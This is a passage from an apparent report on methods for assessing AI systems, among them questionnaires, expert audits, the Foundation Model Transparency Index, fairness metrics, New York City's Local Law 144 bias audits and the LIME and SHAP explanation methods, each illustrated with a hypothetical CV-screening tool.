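That trial showed that people could apply the idea to real algorithms, which has not been shown for most frameworks, but it did not show that a lender who used it would make better decisions. To test that, researchers would have to give two teams the same system, let only one use the framework, and compare the faults they found.

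## Manual methods: questionnaires, expert review and scored disclosure

Unlike most of the conceptual frameworks, a manual method comes with a procedure that an assessor can actually follow. There are three main designs:

| Design | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | An organisation's answers about its own system | Usually the same organisation | A list of gaps, sometimes with a score |
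| Expert review | Interviews, documents and sometimes test results | A team of specialists, often from outside | A report with recommendations, sometimes with a grade |
| Scored disclosure | What a company publishes or reports about itself | Outside scorers | A score that readers can compare across companies |

### Questionnaires

ALTAI, the EU expert group's checklist, opens with questions about fundamental rights, followed by a set of questions for each of the seven requirements. Some questions need only a yes or no, while others require a description of what the organisation did. The expert group recommended that people from several disciplines answer them together. The checklist has no pass mark, so its main product is a list of things the organisation hasn't yet done.

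One question under human oversight is whether the organisation has a procedure to keep users from relying on the system too much. The vendor of the CV tool could answer yes because it tells recruiters in the manual to use their own judgement, and so could an employer that makes recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs before they close a vacancy. Both answers are true, but only the employer's procedure is likely to change what recruiters do.

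Another fairness question is whether the organisation has considered how diverse and representative the people in its data are. The vendor can examine the hiring records it used for tuning, but not the text that another company used to train the underlying language model. The question of whether somebody can safely stop the system is much easier to answer, since recruiters can read the CVs in order of arrival instead.

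Some questionnaires also produce a score. Fehr and colleagues piloted one on three medical AI tools, marking each answer by whether the developer had given the information in full, in part or not at all. One obstacle was limited information about external datasets. A pilot with three tools can show which questions developers struggle to answer, but not whether higher-scoring tools are safer for patients.

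### Expert review

In an expert review, specialists ask the questions and can follow up on a vague answer. Z-Inspection, a method from an international network of researchers, has three stages. The team first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on which parts of the system to examine. In the second stage, it works through scenarios of the system in use. For the CV tool, one scenario might be a recruiter who has one afternoon to review four hundred applications. The team also compares the developer's claims with the evidence and links each problem to the EU's requirements. Finally, it discusses any conflicts between requirements and recommends what to do.

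capAI, which researchers at the University of Oxford published in 2022 to help companies prepare for the AI Act, is closer to an internal audit. Reviewers follow a system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. They write a detailed protocol for the company's own use, a summary for the EU's public database of high-risk systems, and a scorecard that the company can show to customers.

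The ethics audit that the drug company AstraZeneca underwent in late 2021 is unusually well documented, although it used neither method. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) describes observing the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit, and interviewing 18 people involved. AstraZeneca funded this research, and Mökander acknowledges that such funding can create pressure to report good results.

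An outside professional services firm carried out the audit against AstraZeneca's own published principles for ethical data and AI. The auditors reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then examined selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read samples of documentation, but didn't test any models or inspect code or datasets. This surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

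Mökander defends the approach by arguing that auditors don't need to examine a company's models to verify claims about how it manages quality. That seems right, as long as nobody reads the result as a finding about the models.

The choice of projects was a less obvious weakness. AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which of its systems counted as AI, and one manager insisted that their team did no AI, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. Without a full inventory of systems, the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. A company that helps choose the sample could easily leave out its worst system, though there is no sign that AstraZeneca hid anything.

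Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to make outside reviews more uniform. An assessor first identifies the people in each role, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects, and interviews them using a set of questions for that role. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. For each aspect of the system's development and use, the assessor then grades both the process and its outcome against a rubric that describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

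These grades feed into one of four overall verdicts, which Kim and colleagues adapted from financial auditing. The first is that the assessor had inadequate access for the evaluation. The other three range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting best practice. Separating inadequate access from poor performance is a good idea, because otherwise a vendor that refuses to share its test results might look the same as one whose results are bad.

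Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven. They also showed the process to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, most of whom found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable.

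This is more testing than most such tools get. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. But the testing covered only part of the process. The researchers did not collect data, model results or documentation in either pilot, so they had to judge outcomes from interviews alone. They also developed the rubric partly from the first pilot, so the housing tool was its only test on a new case. PwC, a consultancy that sells audits, sponsored the research centre that helped fund the work.

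### Scored disclosure

The best-known example of scored disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score the companies that build large general-purpose models. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point and comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the indicators into 34 "upstream" ones about the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 "downstream" ones about its use and effects.

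Some of the indicators matter directly to the CV vendor. One is whether the developer publishes a log of changes to the model, which would help the vendor work out why rankings had shifted. Another is whether the developer discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions, since a model trained on those questions can look better than it is. No company in the 2025 edition disclosed that overlap adequately.

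In every edition, two members of the index team have scored each company on each indicator, so McCormack and Bendechache's 2024 review is wrong to describe the index as self-scored. Only the source of the information has changed. In 2023 the team gathered what companies had already made public, and in 2024 it required companies to submit reports about themselves. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six others, with an AI agent helping to find material. "Self-reported" therefore fairly describes the 2024 edition and about half of the 2025 one.

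| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Highest score | Agreement between the two scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public material gathered by the team | 37 | 54 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, six compiled by the team | 41 | 95 | 89.4% |

Amazon had the lowest score in 2023, with 12, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest in 2025, with 14 each. IBM's 95 in 2025 was the highest score in any edition.

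Wan and colleagues interpret the fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025 as a decline in transparency, but the tests in the two years were quite different. The team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. They deliberately made some indicators stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. The team also scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

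Some of the decline was still real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Score changes among returning companies also varied widely. Amazon lost 2 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Tougher indicators alone probably wouldn't produce such a spread, though Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report. Comparing companies within an edition is safer than treating the averages as a trend.

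Even within an edition, the index measures whether developers disclose their practices, not whether those practices are good. A developer can earn the point for energy use by publishing the figure, however high it is. The CV vendor could use the index to find a supplier that discloses its practices, but it would still have to judge them itself.

### Would another assessor reach the same result?

The index provides the best evidence here on whether two assessors agree. In 2025 its scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Raw agreement can overstate reliability, because two people who award points at random will also agree fairly often. The average score before companies responded was about 31, and random scoring at that rate would have produced agreement on about 57% of decisions, so the scorers did much better than chance.

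But 138 disagreements among 13 companies is nearly 11 per company. Before the scorers talked, two scorers' totals for the same company could therefore have differed by as much as 11 points, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The scorers also belonged to one team and worked from the same reports, so a separate team that gathered its own material might have disagreed with them more often.

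Replies from the companies changed the scores by a similar amount. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs' score rose by 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. Some of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore reflect whether each assigned staff to respond.

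Most of the indicators are also easy to score, because they concern whether a company has disclosed a particular fact. It is much harder to judge whether recruiters have enough time to question a ranking, and assessors probably agree less often on questions like that. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that differences in assessors' skills or judgements, among other causes, could lead to errors, while two others saw little risk. Kim and colleagues report no trial in which separate assessors graded the same system, and AstraZeneca hired only one firm.

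Such a trial would take fairly little work. Two assessors could grade the same file on the CV tool without conferring, then compare their results. Until somebody does this for a given rubric, an employer can't tell whether the difference between "basic" and "intermediate" reflects the tool or the assessor.

### Time and cost

AstraZeneca's audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, even without technical tests. About four full-time staff also worked on putting AI governance into practice during 2020 and 2021. AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees, so a review of a single tool should take far less time. But even a tenth of the audit's hours would be a lot for a small employer deciding whether to buy CV software.

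The 2025 transparency index took its team a year to produce. Companies had four weeks to write their reports and could get up to two more weeks on request. The team contacted 23 companies but left ten out of the final edition, after two didn't reply and the other eight declined or otherwise didn't take part. One that declined said its staff were too busy.

Delay can also make assessment harder. In both of Kim and colleagues' pilots, people had left the project and taken knowledge with them, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. An assessor who arrives after the system is finished may find that nobody remembers why the first team chose its data. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations with limited resources start early, when they are still deciding whether to build the system. An employer buying a finished CV tool can do the equivalent by assessing it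 before signing the contract.

### When the answers lie with a supplier

All three designs work poorly when the assessed company doesn't have the information, as with the training data of the CV vendor's licensed model. When AstraZeneca's auditors asked about the training data behind one system, an employee replied that they had tried and failed to get it from the external partner.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found similar problems when they interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten said they had to take third parties' compliance on blind faith, and some felt that even a site visit couldn't confirm it. Four worried that data vendors faked people's consent. A buyer has no way to check whether a vendor has mixed in records collected without consent.

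The researchers recruited these people through their own professional networks and didn't include any machine-learning engineers, so the counts don't show how common the problem is across industry. But in *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) also list inaccuracies in outside vendors' datasets among the obstacles to auditing. They add that developers often regard documentation as optional and too time-consuming, so a supplier may not have the answer either.

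Developers of large models disclose least about what the CV vendor would need to know. In 2025 they scored an average of 9.2 out of 34 on the upstream indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, already gave the ten developers an average of 20% on data, compared with 63% on basic facts about the model.

Assessors must decide how to score a missing answer. In the 2025 index, a developer gets the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the company that holds it. It generally also gets the point when a contract forbids disclosure, if it is clear about the contract. This seems fair to developers and rewards honesty, but a reader who sees only the total score could think the information is available when only the supplier has it.

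For the CV tool, it would be better to record "unknown" as a separate answer and name the company that could supply the missing information. The employer could then make that information a condition of the purchase. Mökander similarly recommends adding ethical criteria to existing procurement processes, and warns that a company that questions only the systems it builds itself may give its managers a reason to hand the most sensitive projects to outside suppliers.

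### Box-ticking and what questions can reach

Critics of manual assessment say it rewards paperwork and self-serving answers. Interviews by McCormack and colleagues partly support this. Participants described audits in which having a document mattered more than its quality, and company bonuses that depended on obtaining a certificate. Some said auditors discussed problems with the company before writing anything official, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. These are participants' accounts rather than observed cases, and some concern the ISO 27001 information-security certificate. But a vendor that needs a good ALTAI result to win a contract would have much the same incentives.

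Those incentives remain under outside assessment if the company can choose and pay the assessor or refuse to take part. One of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party review.

Defenders reply that questions can reveal things no metric covers. In the document-tagging pilot, for example, a fairness toolkit could have given the tool a perfect score. Interviews revealed that leaders had pushed for it largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The developers hadn't properly consulted the intended users and were, in one designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". Users received the tool badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

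The example is slightly too convenient, because the firm had already abandoned the tool, so its staff had little reason to defend it. A vendor whose CV tool is selling well might answer the same questions very differently. The reply is a good reason to ask about matters without metrics, but not to believe whatever the vendor says.

AstraZeneca's auditors used open questions instead of a yes-or-no checklist, and one of them told Mökander that the richest information came from follow-up questions. Open questions make it harder to rely on prepared answers, but they leave more to the assessor's judgement, which may make results less consistent.

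Asking for evidence with each answer avoids some of this trade-off. An assessor could ask for last month's log of which low-ranked CVs recruiters opened and how often they changed a ranking, instead of asking whether the employer has a procedure against over-reliance. The assessor would still have to judge whether those numbers are good enough. But an employer without a working procedure would have to admit it had no log or invent one, and inventing a log is riskier than falsely ticking "yes".

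## Automated bias measurement

Finding bias in an employer's log of rankings requires converting the log into figures that can be compared across groups. Toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn can do this automatically.

### What a toolkit computes

A fairness toolkit works from a table with one row per applicant, which records the CV tool's decision, the true outcome and the applicant's group. The decision might be whether the applicant ranked high enough to get an interview, and the outcome whether the applicant was suitable for the job. The toolkit splits the rows by group and counts how often the decision matched the outcome in each group. It doesn't need the CVs or access to the inside of the language model.

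Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 500 are suitable, and the tool selects 500 people, of whom 400 are suitable. In group B, 200 are suitable, and the tool selects 200 people, of whom 160 are suitable. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Symbol | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and selected (true positives) | TP | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable but selected (false positives) | FP | 100 | 40 |
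| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | FN | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (true negatives) | TN | 400 | 760 |

The toolkit then computes measures such as these for each group:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
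| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, in this case 20% / 50% = 0.4. The result depends on which group's rate is the divisor. By default, Fairlearn divides the lowest group rate by the highest, which always gives 0.4 here. In AI Fairness 360, the user labels one group "privileged" and the other "unprivileged", and swapping the labels changes the ratio to 2.5.

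The selection-rate ratio is the only one of these comparisons that doesn't require knowing which applicants were suitable. Both error rates require that information, even for rejected applicants. The employer never sees those applicants at work, so it has to use a substitute, such as an expert's rating of each CV.

### Why the measures conflict

The vendor could use these figures to defend its tool, since in both groups four out of five selected applicants are suitable and 80% of suitable applicants are selected. A critic could reply, just as correctly, that unsuitable applicants from group A are four times as likely to get an interview as those from group B, and that group B's overall selection rate is less than half of group A's.

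In 2016, a dispute arose over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The developer replied that defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when this is true but the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, their error rates must differ too.

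The proof takes only a few steps. Let *p* be the base rate, which is the share of a group that is suitable, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be another name for precision. In a group of *N* applicants:

1. There are *pN* suitable applicants, and the tool selects a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = *pN* × (1 − FNR).
2. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
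3. There are (1 − *p*)*N* unsuitable applicants, so FPR = FP / ((1 − *p*)*N*).

Substituting the first two results into the third gives

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups because precision and the false negative rate are equal. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a tool that never selects an unsuitable applicant, since its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

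The employer can therefore remove one gap only by opening another. It could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% without rejecting additional suitable people, but it would then select 160 unsuitable applicants alongside the 160 suitable ones, and precision for group B would fall to 50%. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision, but it would then select only 125 people from group A and reject 400 of the 500 suitable ones. Equal selection rates would be harder still to achieve, because if the tool selected 500 people from group B, at least 300 of them would be unsuitable.

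*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that in each group, 70% of the applicants with a score of 70% are suitable. The second is that suitable applicants have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for unsuitable applicants.

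These averages are *x* for suitable applicants and *y* for unsuitable ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same for two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the tool gives every suitable applicant a perfect score and every unsuitable one zero.

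### Replies to the impossibility results

People accept the algebra but disagree about how much it matters. Some argue that requiring exact equality is stricter than necessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) found that if small differences are acceptable, many models can come close to equality on several measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. If 250 of group A's applicants were suitable instead of 500, the same precision and false negative rate would produce false positive rates of 6.7% and 5%, a gap many employers would accept. Allowing small differences doesn't help much in the original example, where the base rates are 50% and 20%.

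Hedden (2021) objects in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a perfectly fair predictor can violate nearly all of these measures, with calibration the main exception. In the CV example, suppose the tool predicts each applicant's exact chance of being suitable. In group A, 500 people have an 80% chance and 500 have a 20% chance. In group B, 200 have an 80% chance and 800 have a 5% chance. The tool selects everyone with an 80% chance and nobody else, so it treats people with the same chance identically, whatever their group. On average, this still produces the figures in the tables, including the fourfold gap in false positive rates.

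A tool can be unfair even if its precision is the same for every group. If it ignored qualifications common only in group B, it could still be right about 80% of the people it selected from that group while missing most of the group's other suitable applicants, a problem that would show in its false negative rate.

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the whole debate is too narrow, because its participants take the difference in base rates as given and consider only how an algorithm should respond. An employer could also ask why fewer people in group B are suitable. If the employer requires a certificate that few of them can afford and that isn't needed for the work, dropping the requirement would narrow the gap in base rates, which no choice of metric can do.

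### What the software leaves to people

Somebody has to choose which groups to compare, and a selection tool can pass separate comparisons by sex and by ethnicity while failing one that combines them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply from each of two ethnic groups. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women from the first group, and 30 men and 50 women from the second. The selection rates are then equal for men and women, and for the two ethnic groups. But within the first group, women's selection rate is only 0.6 times men's. Comparing more combinations can reveal more such gaps, but each combination contains fewer people.

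The choice of metric depends on who is harmed by a mistake. In COMPAS, a false positive could mean that somebody who would not have reoffended stayed in jail. In hiring, it means that an unsuitable person gets an interview, which mainly wastes the employer's time. A rejected applicant has more reason to care about the false negative rate. A regulator that wants to know whether a group is being excluded might look at selection rates first, since they don't depend on records of suitability, which may be biased.

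A bias test also requires two thresholds. One is the cut-off on the tool's own score, because a tool that looks balanced among the top 200 applicants may not be balanced among the top 20. The other is the size of the gap between groups that counts as a failure. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although the federal employment regulator calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Setting a different score cut-off for each group would often close the gap, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from doing this by race or sex on employment tests.

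Finally, the recorded outcome may be biased, and a toolkit can't detect that from the table. Suppose past recruiters wrongly marked 100 suitable people in group B as unsuitable, and the CV tool learned to reject the same people. Group B would then have 300 suitable applicants, of whom the tool rejected 140, a false negative rate of 47%. The toolkit would still report 20%, because it would count only the 200 applicants recorded as suitable, of whom the tool rejected 40.

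### How small groups distort a ratio

An unbiased tool can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, especially when one group is small. Suppose a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and it is used on a group of ten people and a large group with a 50% selection rate. If it selects three of the ten, the small group's selection rate is 0.6 times the large group's. If it selects seven, the large group's rate is 0.71 times the small group's. The probability of selecting three or fewer, or seven or more, is about 34%, so the tool would fail the rule about one time in three. With 100 people in the smaller group, it would fail about one time in forty.

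Chance can also hide a real disadvantage. If each member of the ten-person group had only a 30% probability of being selected, the tool would still select four or more of them about 35% of the time, and in those cases the ratio would be at least 0.8. An assessor should therefore report the number of people and a margin of error beside each ratio.

### How practitioners use the toolkits

The most detailed study of toolkit users is *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022). They asked eleven industry practitioners to build a model to identify pupils who needed extra tutoring, using data on about 650 students in Portugal. All eleven had dealt with fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. In an hour-long interview, each participant explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to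 apply it while thinking aloud.

Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring sensitive attributes. None of the seven considered whether other data might reveal the same information. In the CV tool, the name of a women's college or a gap for maternity leave could reveal a person's sex. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute implied.

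The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the problem. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. A CV vendor might similarly reduce its scores to "selected" and "rejected", and so miss a bias in the order of the selected applicants.

Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 56 of whom completed at least one section. Of the 31 who answered a question about their organisation's process for fairness, only five said it had a defined one. Fourteen of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The interviews covered a small group's first hour with unfamiliar software, so experienced users might do better, but time pressure and the lack of a process would affect them too.

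Harris's 2023 study of age bias in CV screening is closer to our example. According to McCormack and Bendechache, Harris concluded that both toolkits required too much human effort to be practical in real-world use. This conclusion is about repairing a biased model, which is harder than measuring its bias.

Johnson and colleagues built fairkit-learn, a toolkit that helps users choose between models. It trains many models and shows the user those for which no other trained model is both fairer and more accurate. In a study with 54 students, those who used it found a better balance between fairness and accuracy than those who used AI Fairness 360 or scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. This suggests that better software can help, but the participants were students and the researchers were testing their own product. The study also took the fairness metrics as given, so it didn't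 test whether users would choose the right one for a real employer.

Specialists also have problems with data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software for the bias audits that New York City requires. They work for a company that sells auditing services, which gives them an interest in showing that automation works, but they list data requirements, data reliability and the inclusion of different demographic groups among their challenges.

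Peer-reviewed papers have examined both AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. IBM's team described AI Fairness 360 in a journal in 2019, a 2020 conference paper compared its methods for reducing bias, and Lee and Singh compared six toolkits, including both of these. McCormack and Bendechache claim in their review that neither toolkit has an accompanying peer-reviewed paper that evaluates it against the state of the art. They cite a study by Johnson and colleagues, which compares AI Fairness 360 with a newer rival. Their claim is too sweeping if it means that the toolkits lack peer-reviewed research, but more defensible if it means that the developers haven't published thorough comparisons with competing tools. There is also little evidence on whether companies that use a toolkit treat people more fairly as a result.

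### New York City's compulsory ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made calculating the selection-rate ratio a legal requirement. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces its judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

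The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get what the law calls an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using the tool whatever ratios it publishes. The law also doesn't require figures for age or disability.

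For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's metrics, argues that this can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution, and reports a case of this in real recruitment data. Suppose the CV tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, all 50 could be from men.

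### Few published audits

In late 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers an employer only if it relies heavily on the tool, for example by giving the tool's output more weight than any other factor, and outsiders can't see this. Two employers using the same CV tool could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the law applies to them. A missing audit could mean that the employer ignored the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered, an ambiguity the researchers call "null compliance".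 Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, which a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination claim. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the 0.8 mark. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below it. (The paper elsewhere says that 96% were above the mark, but its count gives nearly 98%.) Selective publication would explain the contrast with the auditors' experience, though the researchers couldn't prove it.

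Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier finding, because one report can contain dozens of ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 each, so if 2.3% of ratios were low and spread at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

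### What the audits leave out

Missing data make many of the published ratios unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how much the ratios could change if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. Suppose 40 of 100 known women were selected, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150), if none of them were selected, to 60% (90/150), if all were. If the rate for men was 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

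By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The method's assumption is deliberately extreme. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people were distributed across groups in the same proportions as the people whose group was known, the figure fell to 28%. A published ratio of 0.85 may therefore be unreliable if half the applicants declined to state their race.

The rules also let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to exclude groups too small for a reliable ratio, but reliability depends on the number of people in a group rather than their percentage of the data. In an audit of 500 people, the auditor must include a group of ten, although its ratio is mostly noise. In an audit of 200,000, the auditor can omit a group of 3,900, which is large enough for a precise ratio. In practice, the omitted groups were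 often Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

The source of the data can be a larger problem. Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with little or no data from its own hiring. They may also use test data if there are too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which doesn't measure how the tool treats real people. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. Auditors also disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison, even though the formula is simple.

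*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process. An audit of the CV tool alone would miss a recruiter who skips the women on a balanced shortlist.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached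 the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The briefing advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

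Stricter enforcement could increase the number of published audits, but pressure to act on the results has to come from other sources, mainly discrimination law. Under Local Law 144, the employer in the worked example could publish its ratio of 0.4, notify applicants and keep using the CV tool. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against practices with unequal effects. Burrows, a former chair of the federal employment regulator, says the question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, which an impact ratio doesn't show.

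## Automated explanation tools

An impact ratio can show that the CV tool selects fewer people from one group, but not which parts of their CVs lower their scores. Explanation tools are meant to identify those parts. Many use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input, such as a word or a qualification, contributed to one output. The OECD's catalogue lists few explanation tools.

Suppose an applicant's CV lists a relevant certificate and five years' experience. An assessor submits it to the tool in four versions:

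| Version of the CV | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither certificate nor experience | 0.3 |
| Certificate only | 0.5 |
| Experience only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The certificate and the experience together raise the score by 0.5. Alone, the certificate adds 0.2 and the experience adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 appears only when the CV has both. Attribution methods differ partly in how they divide such joint effects.

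### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a CV, it works like this:

1. The software creates thousands of altered copies of the CV by removing random sets of words.
2. It runs each copy through the CV tool and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
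4. It fits a linear model that uses only a few words, perhaps ten, and matches the recorded scores as closely as possible.

The fitting step minimises the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where *f* is the CV tool's score, *g* is the linear model's prediction and π is the weight. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

The best linear fit to the four versions in the table, weighted equally, has a base of 0.25 and adds 0.3 for the certificate and 0.2 for the experience. It predicts 0.75 for the real CV, not 0.8, because a linear model can't represent an effect that requires both items. If a copy with one item missing gets half the weight of the original, and a copy with both missing gets a quarter, the coefficients change to 0.33 and 0.23. The explanation therefore depends on the chosen weighting as well as on the CV tool.

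A real CV has too many possible altered copies for LIME to test them all, so it tests a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, since another sample can give a different explanation.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of feature *i* is

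φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum covers every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the score. φᵢ is therefore the average change in score from adding *i* when the features are added one at a time in a random order.

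Two features can be ordered in only two ways. The certificate adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second (0.8 − 0.4), so its share is the average, 0.3. The experience adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second (0.8 − 0.5), so its share is 0.2. The shares sum to the 0.5 that needed explaining.

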